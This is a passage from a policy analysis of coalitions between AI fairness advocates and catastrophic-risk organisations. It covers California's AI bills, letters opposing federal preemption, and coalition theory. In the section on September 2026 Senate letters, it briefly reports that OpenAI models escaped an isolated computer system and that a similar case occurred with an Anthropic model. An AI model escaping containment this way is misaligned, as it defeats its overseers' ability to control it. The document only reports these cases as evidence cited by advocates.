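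The final text gave the signatories of the April 2025 letter led by 5Rights part of what they asked for. Providers can no longer ignore fundamental rights altogether, but they are the first to judge whether their own model's discrimination is serious enough to study.

### Whether support runs one way

Fairness advocates seem to back bills on frontier models more often than catastrophic-risk organisations back bills on discrimination. The clearest comparison is from California in September 2025, when the legislature was considering both SB 53, on frontier models, and AB 1018, on automated decisions. TechEquity Action and SEIU California, the sponsors of AB 1018, registered support for SB 53, as did Oakland Privacy. The Future of Life Institute and Redwood Research supported SB 53 but are not on AB 1018's list of supporters. Among organisations that bridge the two groups, Economic Security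 California Action supported both bills, while Encode, which co-sponsored SB 53, was not on AB 1018's list.

These counts are weak evidence that the two sides differ in their willingness to help each other, because there are far more fairness organisations. Suppose 60 fairness groups and six catastrophic-risk groups are active in California, and each has a 5% chance of endorsing a bill from the other side. On average, three fairness groups would back a given frontier bill. The chance that no catastrophic-risk group would back a given discrimination bill is 0.95^6, or about 74%, and the chance that none would back either of two such bills is about 54%. The lack of any catastrophic-risk endorsements for AB 2930 and AB 1018 is therefore roughly what one would expect even if both sides were equally willing to help.

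Specialisation is another innocent explanation. An organisation that studies bioweapons may know nothing about tenant screening and may prefer not to advise legislators on it. In 2024 the ACLU and EFF also opposed AB 2930, which gave outsiders a good reason to stay out. That reason no longer applied by 2025, when neither organisation was listed as an opponent of AB 1018.

The contents of the bills probably affected who supported them more than small staffs or lobbying rules did. SB 53 promised whistleblower protection and public computing power, which a union or a consumer group might want for its own reasons. AB 1018 offered catastrophic-risk researchers almost nothing, especially after it excluded most generative AI. The limits on how much American charities can spend on lobbying apply to civil rights charities too, and a letter of support takes little time or money.

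There are clear exceptions outside California. The Future Society, which had supported SB 1047, also signed the 5Rights letter asking providers to assess discrimination. The Future of Life Institute asked in 2022 for strict liability that would have covered hiring tools, and its 2023 licensing proposal with Encode included independent checks for bias. In each case the organisation wanted discrimination covered by a law that also dealt with general-purpose AI. Catastrophic-risk organisations thus have a record of supporting protection against discrimination within broader laws, but not of supporting bills devoted to it.

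## Coalitions behind California's frontier bills and the letters to Congress

In June 2024, two of the 39 registered supporters of SB 1047 were fairness advocates. In September 2025, ten of the 54 organisations supporting its successor, SB 53, were fairness advocates. Both bills covered models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP, so the coalition for regulating frontier models seems to have widened. Over much the same period, organisations of fairness advocates and of catastrophic-risk researchers began signing letters that asked Congress to leave state AI laws alone.

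### The supporters of SB 1047 and SB 53

The earlier list comes from the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), an analysis dated 18 June. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection published the later one on 11 September 2025. It has 56 entries, but three of them are Encode. Sorted by their main concern, the organisations fall into these categories:

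| Main concern or type | SB 1047, June 2024 | SB 53, September 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic risk | 13 | 14 |
| Fairness, including unions, consumer and privacy groups | 2 | 10 |
| Bridging organisations | 2 | 2 |
| Children, parents, young people and education | 0 | 13 |
| Companies and investors | 20 | 8 |
| Other | 2 | 7 |
| Total | 39 | 54 |

Some of these classifications are debatable. Gladstone AI is listed as a company but studies catastrophic risks, and the Midas Project is listed under catastrophic risk but monitors AI companies more generally. Reclassifying a few such names would not change the overall pattern.

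The number of catastrophic-risk organisations hardly changed, while the number of companies fell by more than half. The largest new category was groups concerned with children and young people, such as Common Sense Media and Mothers Against Media Addiction. The coalition therefore gained more child-safety groups than fairness groups.

The ten fairness advocates that supported SB 53 were mostly labour, consumer and privacy organisations. They included the California Federation of Labor Unions, TechEquity Action and the Center for Digital Democracy, but no national civil rights organisation. Oakland Privacy and EFF had both been listed under "support if amended" for SB 1047 in 2024. Oakland Privacy fully supported SB 53, while EFF was listed as neither a supporter nor an opponent.

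Only ten of the 39 original supporters clearly reappear on the 2025 list, including SEIU California, Redwood Research and the AI research company Elicit. The other 29 did not necessarily dislike SB 53. An organisation has to send a new letter for each new bill, and a small start-up that had signed once might not have bothered again.

Supporter lists for the same bill also vary. In April 2024, the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* named 41 supporters. Two months later, the Assembly committee's list omitted five of them, including the Future of Life Institute and a council of the Iron Workers union, and added SEIU California, the Latino Community Foundation and Chapman University.

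The Future of Life Institute had recommended independent audits in April, and the June amendments added them, so it probably had not changed its mind. It had also warned that large technology companies could gain influence over the bill's public computing cluster through private donations. That concern is more typical of the AI Now Institute than of an organisation known for warning about extinction.

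Timing exaggerates the growth in support. The SB 1047 list dates from June 2024, more than two months before the bill's final vote, while the SB 53 list dates from the last days of the session. SB 1047 may have gained more support from fairness advocates over the summer. By June, three had supported it at some point, if the Iron Workers are included.

### Lighter duties, recruitment and politics

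SB 53 may have drawn its broader coalition because it demanded much less of developers. The June 2024 version of SB 1047 prohibited developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and required them to be able to shut down any copies they controlled. For a model that cost $100 million to develop, excluding labour, the fine could reach $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. SB 53 relies mainly on disclosure, and its maximum fine is $1 million.

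Business opposition to SB 53 was weaker than it had been to SB 1047 the year before. Anthropic supported SB 53 and contrasted it with the earlier bill's "prescriptive technical mandates." The number of registered opponents fell from 21 for SB 1047 to nine for SB 53. Four of those nine, including the California Chamber of Commerce and TechNet, had opposed SB 1047 outright but said they would drop their opposition to SB 53 if legislators amended it.

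Lighter duties are a less convincing explanation for why the new unions and consumer groups joined, since such groups usually want stricter rules. SEIU California had already supported the stricter bill. Legislators also made some of the largest cuts to SB 53, including the removal of audits, only days before the September analysis. Most supporters had probably registered by then, so those cuts can't be why they joined.

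The bills' other provisions don't explain much either. Both included whistleblower protection and CalCompute, a planned public computing cluster. Only SB 1047 would have required cloud companies and frontier developers to publish their prices and not discriminate unlawfully between customers. Economic Security California Action defended this rule by arguing that Amazon, Google and Microsoft controlled access to both computing power and large models. Someone worried about corporate power therefore had more to gain from SB 1047.

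One difference did favour SB 53, which gave unions three of the 14 seats on the consortium that will plan CalCompute, and another three to ethicists, consumer advocates and similar groups. The June 2024 version of SB 1047 had left the planning to the state's technology department and its consultants. SB 53 also places the cluster at the University of California if possible, which gave the university an obvious reason to support the bill. But a later version of SB 1047 had a consortium too, so CalCompute can explain only part of the change.

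Recruitment by the sponsors is another possibility. Two bridging organisations, Encode and Economic Security California Action, sponsored both bills. The lists sometimes give the second under the name of its national affiliate, Economic Security Project Action. The third sponsor was the Center for AI Safety Action Fund for SB 1047 and the Secure AI Project for SB 53.

The sponsors of SB 1047 gave different reasons for supporting it. The Center for AI Safety wrote to legislators about extinction, Encode emphasised national security and public safety, and Economic Security California Action wrote about competition. A bridging organisation can be useful because it can approach a union about economic power and a safety researcher about dangerous models, without asking either to accept the other's priorities.

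Both bridging organisations were already sponsors in 2024, so their sponsorship alone can't explain why more fairness advocates joined in 2025. But they had another year to find allies, and they no longer shared the sponsorship with an organisation best known for its statement on extinction. Encode began as a youth movement, and SB 53's new supporters included the Young People's Alliance and the Youth Power Project. This is consistent with Encode having recruited them, but the lists of supporters don't record who asked whom to sign.

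Some groups may also have exchanged support for SB 53 and AB 1018, the bill on automated decisions. But Encode, a sponsor of SB 53, did not register support for AB 1018, so any such exchange did not include every SB 53 sponsor.

Little in the official publicity for SB 53 seems aimed at fairness advocates. *Senator Wiener’s Landmark AI Bill Awaits Newsom’s Decision*, which Senator Scott Wiener released after the bill passed, quoted eight supporters, none from a union or a civil rights group. The computer scientist Stuart Russell said AI companies faced fewer legal requirements than sandwich shops. Wiener's office also stressed that the bill created no new liability for harm caused by AI, which would be unlikely to attract groups that want a private right of action.

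The politics also changed between SB 1047 and SB 53. After Newsom vetoed SB 1047, he asked a group of academics for advice, and Wiener could present SB 53 as a way to carry out their recommendations. In May 2025, a US House committee approved a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws. Eight of SB 53's later supporters, or their national affiliates, signed a letter against the ban that month. They included SEIU California, TechEquity, Common Sense Media, Encode and Economic Security Project Action.

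The Senate rejected the ban on 1 July, and Wiener announced the expanded version of SB 53 the same month. A consumer group that had just defended states' right to regulate AI had a new reason to help California use it. But a group that favours state regulation would probably sign the letter and support the bill even if neither had influenced the other.

Lighter duties probably won over some companies and softened the opposition, while recruitment and the threat from Congress brought in more of the new fairness and children's groups. Those last two causes are hard to separate because both bridging sponsors also campaigned against the federal ban.

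### The 2025 letters against federal preemption

SB 53 includes a preemption provision that stops cities and counties from adopting their own rules on frontier models. Legislators added it late, so it is weak evidence of what the bill's supporters wanted. Their position on federal preemption was much clearer.

About 140 organisations signed the letter of 19 May 2025, published as the National Consumer Law Center's *Opposition to Federal Preemption of State AI Laws* (2025). They warned that the ban would protect even a company that deliberately designed a harmful algorithm. Their examples ranged from biased health care decisions to help with biological weapons, so the letter covered the concerns of both fairness advocates and catastrophic-risk researchers.

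The signatories were less balanced than the examples. They included the Leadership Conference, EPIC and the Distributed AI Research Institute, whose founder, Timnit Gebru, is a prominent critic of the AI safety movement. Encode and Economic Security Project Action signed too, as did Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), which also works on both sets of concerns. No organisation devoted mainly to catastrophic risk signed. Fairness advocates were therefore willing to campaign alongside organisations that work on both, but the letter is not a joint endorsement by the two groups.

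The signatories admitted that they would "undoubtedly disagree with each other" about some of the non-AI provisions in a large budget package.

In June, the progressive campaign group Demand Progress (2025) produced a Senate version of the letter. The complaint in the May text was that a company "making" harmful technology would escape accountability, and the Senate version changed "making" to "making or using". The addition matters to fairness advocates because a landlord or employer that uses a biased system usually did not build it.

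Civil rights groups also wrote to the Senate separately that month. More than 50 organisations, including the ACLU and EFF, signed *The Leadership Conference Letter With 50+ Signatures to U.S. Senate* from The Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights. Economic Security Project Action was the only bridging organisation to sign.

This letter focused on discrimination and did not mention weapons or loss of control. The signatories wanted to save state laws that require accuracy standards or independent tests for facial recognition. They noted that six of the seven people known to have been misidentified by such systems were Black. They also defended Colorado's AI Act, which legislators later narrowed.

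Congress considered preemption again in the autumn, this time in the annual defence bill. Demand Progress' *Opposition to Federal Preemption of State AI Laws within the NDAA* (2025), a letter of 19 November, had about 250 signatories. Many of the new signatories were parents' groups or campaigners against nuclear power and data centres. The AI Now Institute and the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law also joined.

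This time at least one signatory, the Alliance for Secure AI, came from the catastrophic-risk side. Encode signed again. ARI did not, but its letter to the Senate the following February showed that it still opposed preemption. An organisation can leave a letter unsigned because of a deadline or because it prefers to lobby alone.

EFF wrote its own letter opposing broad preemption, whether through the defence bill, a separate bill or an executive order. In December, Transparency International U.S.'s *Opposition to Federal Preemption of State AI Laws* (2025) argued that preemption would endanger whistleblowers inside AI companies and the state protections its signatories had helped to promote. Fairness advocates and catastrophic-risk researchers share this concern, since an employee might report either a biased system or a dangerous one. Congress left preemption out of the defence bill that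 month.

### The Great American AI Act

The draft Great American AI Act, which Representatives Obernolte and Trahan released on 4 June 2026, included audits for frontier developers and a three-year freeze on state laws about AI development. States could still regulate how people and companies deployed AI.

House Democrats rejected the draft within hours, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). Ben Winters, in the Consumer Federation of America's *CFA Statement on the “Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026”* (2026), said the draft would create a "weak and convoluted" regulatory system. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported a safety group's complaint that it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. State lawmakers opposed the freeze in a letter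 of 16 June, which Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) published.

Two days later, more than 130 groups asked congressional leaders to reject the draft. In Demand Progress' *Opposition to the Great American AI Act* (2026), they argued that the distinction between developing and deploying AI would collapse in practice:

1. A state tells a company that its model must not help anyone build a biological weapon.
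2. The company can comply reliably only by changing how it trains the model, because filters added afterwards are a weak defence.
3. The company argues in court that the state has regulated development, which the federal law forbids.

The signatories said the same would happen with "an algorithm that denies loans on the basis of race". They also thought the threat of a lawsuit could be enough for preemption to succeed, since a state attorney general with a small budget might not risk years of litigation against a very rich company.

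The argument is stronger for rules about weapons than for rules about loans. A state could tell banks not to use any model that discriminates. That would regulate deployment, and a bank could comply by switching to another product. A duty to test a frontier model for dangerous skills before release is much harder to describe as a rule about deployment. If courts applied the distinction as intended, SB 53 would probably not survive, but many state laws on hiring and housing would.

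Federal audits were meant to make up for the preemption of state laws. A catastrophic-risk organisation might reasonably consider giving up SB 53, which requires no audits, for a federal law that requires them twice a year. Fairness advocates would get little in return for any state laws they lost, because the audits would cover a developer's safety framework rather than bias. This kind of preemption could therefore divide two groups that had opposed a complete ban on state laws.

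The list of signatories is consistent with such a division. The Alliance for Secure AI signed the June letter, along with Economic Security Project Action and its California affiliate. The Future of Life Institute, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, the Secure AI Project, Encode and ARI did not. But neither did the Leadership Conference or EPIC, which had both signed in November. Those two groups' absence can't be due to enthusiasm for preemption, so the absence of the others is only weak evidence of a division.

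Even the figure of 130 is approximate. The list of signatories includes the Minnesota House of Representatives and the Minnesota State Senate, presumably because individual members signed.

The Future of Life Institute and Encode had also signed the Tech Oversight Project's letter against preemption a few weeks earlier. The five group letters therefore divide as follows:

| Letter | Catastrophic-risk organisations | Bridging organisations |
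|---|---|---|
| Demand Progress and others, May 2025 | None | Encode, ARI, Economic Security Project Action |
| Leadership Conference, June 2025 | None | Economic Security Project Action |
| Demand Progress, November 2025 | Alliance for Secure AI | Encode, Economic Security Project Action |
| Tech Oversight Project, May 2026 | At least the Future of Life Institute | At least Encode |
| Demand Progress, June 2026 | Alliance for Secure AI | Economic Security Project Action and its California affiliate |

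Fairness advocates signed all five letters. Those of November 2025, May 2026 and June 2026 count as joint endorsements of the position that Congress should not preempt state AI laws, though few catastrophic-risk organisations signed each one. The signatories agreed on who may regulate AI, which is easier than agreeing on what the rules should be.

The draft has made little visible progress. It was a discussion draft, released to gather comments before formal introduction, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte unveils bipartisan AI framework* (2026), although Demand Progress' *130+ Groups Ask Congress to Reject AI Preemption Bill* describes it as a bill that Obernolte and Trahan had introduced. The FRONTIER Act, which House members introduced in July, grew out of the broader draft, the Washington Examiner reported.

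Eleven AI bills cleared committee over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by 17 September, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). One of them would require transparency, incident reporting and outside audits from developers of advanced AI, a description that fits the FRONTIER Act. Any bill Congress has not passed by the end of its term in January 2027 will lapse, and its supporters will have to start again.

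### Two letters to the Senate in September 2026

Two coalitions wrote to Senate leaders within two days of each other in September 2026. On the 14th, nine civil rights, housing and consumer organisations objected to Section 10509 of a digital assets bill, which would let financial firms run AI test projects with exemptions from the laws that normally apply. The signatories included the Leadership Conference, the Legal Defense Fund and the National Fair Housing Alliance.

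They gave examples of what the section might allow. A lender could receive protection from enforcement even if evidence showed that its system had unlawfully rejected Black mortgage applicants who were as creditworthy as white ones. Another firm could get permission not to collect data on borrowers' race, and regulators would struggle to detect discrimination. Reports to Congress could not name the firms taking part, so outsiders would not know which systems to investigate.

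The nine organisations also cited the escape of OpenAI's models in July and a similar case involving an Anthropic model in Britain. They concluded that AI could not yet be tested safely where regulations were suspended. Civil rights groups were thus using evidence of loss of control to oppose a rule on lending. This was one of their weaker arguments, and much less relevant than the point about secrecy. OpenAI's models escaped from an isolated computer system, whereas a financial test project is a legal arrangement in which a firm deals with real customers under looser rules, so a mortgage model could harm people without escaping.

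On the 16th, 20 organisations asked the Senate for binding rules on the most advanced AI. Their letter, which Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) published, set out three minimum requirements:

- the government, rather than AI companies, should set enforceable safety standards
- independent audits of AI models should be mandatory
- federal law should be a floor, so that states could add stricter rules.

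The signatories came from both groups. The Future of Life Institute, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, the Secure AI Project and FAR.AI, which does safety research, signed alongside Consumer Reports, Public Citizen, Public Knowledge and Common Cause. Encode, ARI and Economic Security Project Action also signed. Malo Bourgon of MIRI signed as an individual, presumably because he saw binding standards as an improvement even if they fell short of the halt MIRI wants.

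The letter to the Senate is better evidence of agreement on audits than SB 53's list of supporters, because its signatories explicitly asked for audits. Two consumer groups, Consumer Reports and Public Citizen, also endorsed the letter's claim that advanced AI poses "substantial catastrophic and plausibly existential risks to humanity". Organisations sign letters for many reasons, so not everyone at either group necessarily believes this.

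The Future of Life Institute, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, the Secure AI Project, Encode and ARI did not sign the June letter, but probably not because they supported the three-year freeze. In the September letter, all five asked for states to keep the power to go beyond federal law.

Only Common Cause signed both September letters. The letters were about different legislation and did not conflict, since Congress could keep fair-lending laws in force during AI trials and also set standards for frontier models. The small overlap in signatories therefore does not prove a split between civil rights and safety organisations. The Future of Life Institute did not sign the letter on financial trials, but neither did Consumer Reports or Public Citizen, which both work on consumer protection, so we can infer little from the institute's absence.

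The absence of civil rights groups from the second letter matters more. The Leadership Conference had asked for independent audits in July and had opposed preemption since 2025, so it shared at least two of the coalition's aims in some form. The organisers may not have invited it, or it may have been busy with the digital assets bill. But the second letter was about advanced models and did not mention discrimination, so a civil rights group that signed it would have been supporting audits that might never look for bias.

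Groups continued to write letters around the November elections. In October, Guardrails Action, which had signed the June letter against preemption, warned candidates that they would face "active, mobilized opposition" if they did not commit to safety regulation, according to *Progressive groups lay out AI demands for candidates* (Gold, 2026). The civil rights groups sent their letter to Democratic leaders on 1 December, again asking for independent audits and a right to sue.

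Two largely separate coalitions, one concerned with advanced models and the other mainly with discrimination, asked Congress for independent audits in less than three months. If legislators put both kinds of audit in one bill and an amendment dropped one of them, the coalitions' responses would show how much they were willing to help each other.

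## Why the groups agree on some instruments and split on others

In September 2026, consumer groups and catastrophic-risk organisations asked the US Senate for independent audits in the same letter. Yet no catastrophic-risk organisation had registered support for AB 2930 or AB 1018, California's main bills on automated decisions. Five explanations could account for this uneven record:

- Information: both groups can use better information about AI without agreeing on which risk matters most. They should therefore agree on incident reporting and audits, and disagree more about rules that restrict what companies may do.
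- Trigger: a legal duty begins when some event or condition, its trigger, occurs. The groups should agree if the trigger can cover both kinds of harm, and only one group should back the instrument if it can't.
- Opponent: groups unite against whoever threatens them both. They should agree wherever AI companies or their trade associations are fighting a rule that either group wants.
- Bridging: organisations with contacts in both groups, or funders who pay for both, bring them together. Agreement should appear where Encode, Economic Security California Action and similar organisations are active.
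- Power: fairness advocates fear that a few companies will control AI, while catastrophic-risk researchers fear that dangerous AI will spread to too many people. The groups should split over licences and open weights, and agree on rules that restrain large developers without shutting out their rivals.

More than one of these can be true. A bridging organisation may recruit signatories by pointing to a common opponent, for example.

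### Eight instruments

In the table, "yes" means the explanation predicts the recorded outcome, "partly" means it predicts some of it, and "no" means it predicts a different outcome. A dash means the explanation makes no clear prediction or the record contains too little evidence to test it.

| Instrument | Recorded outcome | Information | Trigger | Opponent | Bridging | Power |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
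| Incident reporting | Both want a duty to report, but mostly for different events | Partly | Yes | Partly | Partly | – |
| Independent audits | Both want audits, but of different things, and some fairness advocates distrust them | Partly | Yes | Partly | Partly | Partly |
| Liability | Both want developers to pay for harm and oppose broad legal shields | No | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Compute thresholds | Only catastrophic-risk organisations ask for them as a separate instrument | Yes | Yes | No | No | – |
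| Licensing | Mostly catastrophic-risk researchers, though consumer and labour groups have backed something close to it | Partly | Partly | Partly | No | Partly |
| Limits on open weights | Too few recorded positions to judge | – | – | – | – | – |
| Automated-decision rules | Fairness advocates and a bridging organisation, but no catastrophic-risk organisation | No | Yes | No | Partly | – |
| Opposition to preemption | Organisations from both groups sign the same letters | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | – |

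The trigger explanation works best, fitting six of the seven instruments that have enough evidence. Preemption fits because a broad federal ban would remove state laws on both kinds of harm.

This explanation succeeds partly by definition. Two groups count as agreeing on an instrument, rather than just using the same word for it, if one statute could satisfy both. That is nearly the same as saying one trigger could cover both harms, so incident reporting and audits are poor tests of the explanation. Thresholds, automated-decision rules and preemption are better tests, because their outcomes depend on what each group asked for.

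The rows also aren't independent. In July 2025 SB 53 contained a reporting duty, an audit requirement and a compute threshold, which means largely the same organisations helped produce three of the outcomes. Cause and effect could also run the other way, since a bill's author may choose a trigger to suit the supporters the bill already has.

Legislatures also limit what groups can endorse in public. Lake (2026), in *What Survives Legalisation?*, compared submissions to the European Commission's 2020 consultation on AI with the final AI Act. Views about oversight, regulatory design and administrative responsibility remained more visible in the Act than broad statements of values. This is a master's thesis about one law, but the same may happen elsewhere. If so, reporting duties and audits would appear in many bills, and both groups would often be listed as supporters, even if they agreed just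 as much about something harder to write into law.

### The misfits: liability and audits

Liability has drawn wide support from both groups, which a shared interest in information doesn't fully explain. A court may order a company to hand over documents, but the main purpose of liability is to make someone pay. The groups probably agree on it because a rule that applies after the harm doesn't require anyone to say beforehand which harm is most likely. If legislators defined harm broadly enough, a rejected tenant and the family of someone killed in an AI-assisted attack could use the same right to sue.

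The trigger doesn't explain everything about liability. The AI LEAD Act omits discrimination, which might explain why the Leadership Conference isn't among its endorsers, but doesn't explain why the Future of Life Institute isn't either.

Liability can't show whether the groups' agreement depends on what triggers an instrument or on having a shared opponent, because AI developers would be the defendants in both groups' lawsuits. Automated-decision rules offer about the cleanest comparison available. The California Chamber of Commerce fought both SB 53 and AB 1018, so the two bills' supporters shared an opponent. Yet catastrophic-risk organisations didn't sign on to AB 1018, which was triggered by decisions about matters such as a job or a home. This favours the trigger explanation only weakly, because there are so few catastrophic-risk organisations that perhaps none would have signed anyway.

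The information explanation works less well for audits, because an auditor has to know what to look for. Comparing the rates at which software selects Black and white applicants takes different data and staff from testing whether a model can break into a network, so legislators who require only one of these audits have already chosen between risks.

The explanation fits better when the person using the instrument can choose which risk to investigate or report, as under a safe harbour for outside researchers or the federal whistleblower bill. Legislators then don't have to decide whether bias or weapons is the more important risk.

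The AI Now Institute's worry that audits will displace firmer measures is political, and someone can share it and still want to know what an audit would find.

### Coalitions without shared priorities

The advocacy coalition framework, a political science theory about such alliances, assumes that people simplify politics through beliefs at three levels (Weible and Nohrstedt 2012). Deep core beliefs are basic values, policy core beliefs concern one area of policy, and secondary beliefs concern narrow matters such as the choice of instrument.

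The two groups differ most in their more fundamental beliefs. Bristow and colleagues link AI ethics to the value of helping those who bear the heaviest burdens, and alignment to the value of protecting the greatest number of people, including future generations. They also think one root disagreement is over how likely AI is to escape human control, which would be a policy core belief. Whether a developer should have 72 hours or 15 days to report an accident is a secondary matter.

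The standard version of the theory predicts that members of a coalition agree more on policy core beliefs than on details. Fairness advocates and catastrophic-risk researchers would then belong to separate coalitions, and their joint letters would be surprising. But the theory's evidence comes mostly from long-established disputes.

Ingold, Wiedemann and colleagues (2025), in *Analyzing Beliefs and Coordination in Nascent Policy Subsystems*, studied three newer policy subsystems in Switzerland. They surveyed 22 organisations on fracking in the canton of Neuchâtel, 47 on food waste and 37 on antimicrobial resistance. Each organisation ranked general aims such as environmental protection, rated specific instruments and named the organisations it coordinated with strongly. They then divided the organisations into two clusters by their aims, and separately into two clusters by their views on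 instruments.

Divisions over aims matched poorly with divisions over instruments. On fracking, six green and left-wing organisations stood apart in their aims, while four others stood apart on instruments because they opposed a ban. Organisations also often coordinated outside their own cluster. On antimicrobial resistance, the five that opposed market-based measures reported 24% of the possible links to everyone else, while the others reported only 16% of the possible links among themselves. Ingold and colleagues connect such patterns with "coalitions of convenience", and note that earlier research found that shared opponents, trust and resources matter as well as shared beliefs.

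Three Swiss disputes are a thin basis for predictions about American politics, but they make it less puzzling that a union and an organisation worried about extinction might support the same bill. AI policy also resembles a new issue in one important way, since Congress and the states are still fighting over who should regulate it. But it is no longer new to state legislators, who introduced more than 1,200 AI bills in 2025 and enacted almost 150, according to *Mapping AI Policy* (Curl and Rozenshtein, 2026). If AI policy settles as older issues did, the two groups may divide more according to their main beliefs, and joint letters could become rarer.

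Whether fairness advocates and catastrophic-risk researchers form one coalition or two depends on the question being studied. In *The Dynamics of AI Policymaking in the US*, Müller-Perron and a co-author find two coalitions during the Biden administration, one for minimal regulation and one for stricter controls. Both groups would mostly fall on the stricter side. In *Between Fundamental Rights and Existential Risks*, Fenner (2026) looks only at civil society and the EU's AI Act, and finds a deep division between established digital rights groups and newer organisations focused on existential risk. Fenner thinks one side's idea of risk will probably win, because civil society has so little influence in Brussels to share. The analysis covers two very active organisations chosen to represent the division, so it can't show how many others fall in between.

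A list of signatories also can't show whether shared beliefs came before the alliance or after it. *The Hierarchy of Beliefs and Coordination* (Kammerer and Ingold, 2025) studied this question using three rounds of surveys on Swiss climate policy from 2004 to 2022. Organisations tended to choose partners who shared their beliefs, but they also came to share their partners' beliefs. In September 2026, Consumer Reports and Public Citizen signed a letter that described the risks of advanced AI as catastrophic and plausibly existential. They may have already held that view, or their allies may have persuaded them. Finding out would require comparing their positions over several years.

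### Threats that come and go

Research on social movements offers a way to test the opponent explanation. *Social movement coalitions* (Van Dyke and Amos, 2017), a review of this research, found that threats often help coalitions form, and that some coalitions break up when the threat passes. One American antiwar coalition dissolved after the Democrats won the White House, because many of its members had seen Republican leaders as the problem.

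If preemption is what holds the AI coalition together, joint work should fade once Congress stops considering it. So far, Congress has not set it aside for long. It left preemption out of the defence bill in December 2025, but *Inside the Massive Advocacy Blitz to Set AI Regulations* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard" on 20 March 2026.

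Preemption of American state laws was not at stake in Europe, but in April 2025 The Future Society joined fairness advocates in asking for discrimination to go on the main list of systemic risks in the EU's code of practice. The two groups can therefore cooperate without preemption to oppose, though these signatories did have something else to oppose, a draft that had made many systemic risks optional.

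The groups can also share an opponent in a single company. At least seven nonprofits that had criticised OpenAI received subpoenas during its legal battle with Elon Musk, according to NBC News' *OpenAI accused of using legal tactics to silence nonprofits* (2025). The nonprofits called the demands overly broad and intimidating. According to Fortune's *A 3-person policy non-profit that worked on California's AI safety law* (2025), OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, replied that Encode had supported Musk in the lawsuit and that its funding was not "fully disclosed", which he said raised legitimate questions.

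Some of OpenAI's critics came from outside AI policy. Orson Aguilar, the head of LatinoProsperity, helps lead the Eyes on OpenAI coalition, which formed after OpenAI considered ending its nonprofit control, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Why the $130 Billion OpenAI Foundation Has Other Nonprofits on Edge*. That dispute was about how to govern one company, so a coalition member's position on it would not determine their views on compute thresholds or bias tests.

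Such fights may strengthen an alliance more than the facts justify. Weible and Nohrstedt describe a "devil shift", in which people exaggerate their opponents' power and malice because they remember losses longer than gains. Campaigners who have lost several bills to the same trade association may be especially prone to this, and so may a company that suspects its critics of working for a rival.

### Bridging organisations and funders

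Van Dyke and Amos emphasise the importance of people with contacts in several organisations. For example, past collaborations and the social ties of five activists explained which groups joined Win Without War, a coalition against the Iraq war. A similar study of SB 53 would need to establish who approached SEIU California or TechEquity Action, and whether they already knew each other. Without that information, Encode's presence on a list doesn't show whether Encode recruited the other signatories or all of them responded to the same bill.

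Bridging organisations aren't enough by themselves to make the groups agree. Economic Security California Action supported AB 1018, but no catastrophic-risk organisation joined it. The groups can also agree without a bridging organisation. In Europe, the Future of Life Institute and consumer groups separately asked for strict liability, and no bridging organisation appears to have connected their requests.

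Van Dyke and Amos suggest that close, lasting coalitions need more shared ideology than loose or temporary ones. Some loose coalitions may benefit from having several reasons for the same demand. In the late nineteenth century, for example, American farmers campaigned for clean food because they feared big business in the East, while temperance campaigners did so because they thought impure food encouraged drinking. Signing a joint letter is a very loose form of alliance. A permanent joint organisation would have to decide which bills deserved its staff's time, which would make the disagreement over priorities hard to avoid.

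There is much less evidence about funding. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *How Philanthropy Built, Lost, and Could Reclaim the A.I. Race* reports that the two fields began with largely different donors. By 2017 an initiative on the ethics and governance of AI, run by centres at MIT and Harvard, had raised $26 million from the Omidyar Network, the Knight and Hewlett foundations and the LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman. In 2015 Open Philanthropy, funded largely by the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, began giving tens of millions of dollars for research on AI's risks and potential, and Musk gave the Future of Life Institute $10 million. Separate funding may help explain why the fields grew apart, but not why organisations from both later signed the same letters.

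The one reported link between a catastrophic-risk organisation and a bridging one is that Encode received money from the Future of Life Institute, according to an article on the website of the cryptocurrency exchange MEXC. Even if this is right, it doesn't show that the institute chose Encode's positions, and it isn't evidence about fairness advocates' funding. A proper test would use grant records to see whether organisations changed which bills they supported after receiving money, compared with similar organisations that received none.

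Money could also affect what a coalition asks for. Van Dyke and Amos cite the Ogoni people of Nigeria, who played down their main demand, indigenous rights and autonomy, and emphasised environmental damage to win support from international groups such as Greenpeace. A small civil rights organisation might feel similar pressure in a coalition with a richer partner. The Pro-Human AI Declaration leaves out discrimination, but a wish to attract conservatives explains the omission at least as well.

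### Concentration and spread

The power explanation addresses a conflict between policies. Curl and Rozenshtein note that decentralising AI may make enforcement harder. A regulator can inspect five licensed developers fairly easily, but those five may then control the technology. If thousands of people can run and alter a powerful model, no company controls it, but no regulator can easily supervise them all.

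Bristow and colleagues list the power of AI companies, individual control over AI systems and the risks of open models among the questions that divide people who work on AI. These questions don't neatly separate fairness advocates from catastrophic-risk researchers. In 2024 the Future of Life Institute, a catastrophic-risk group, warned that large technology companies might use donations to influence California's planned public computing cluster. Fairness advocates also have reason to worry about the spread of image generators that people can use for harassment.

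The declaration of March 2026 also counts against a simple version of the explanation. Public Citizen, Common Cause and TechEquity backed a very strong central control, under which overseers would review highly autonomous systems before development and could prohibit them. But the declaration also included principles on monopolies, and the overseers would not be the companies themselves. Fairness advocates may object more to control that benefits the largest developers than to control itself. If so, a licensing bill with strict competition rules should attract more of them than one without.

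Open weights should be the best test, because limiting their publication restricts the spread of AI and can also increase concentration. But the organisations in the two groups have made too few clear statements about them. Researchers provide more evidence about openness.

### Evidence from research papers

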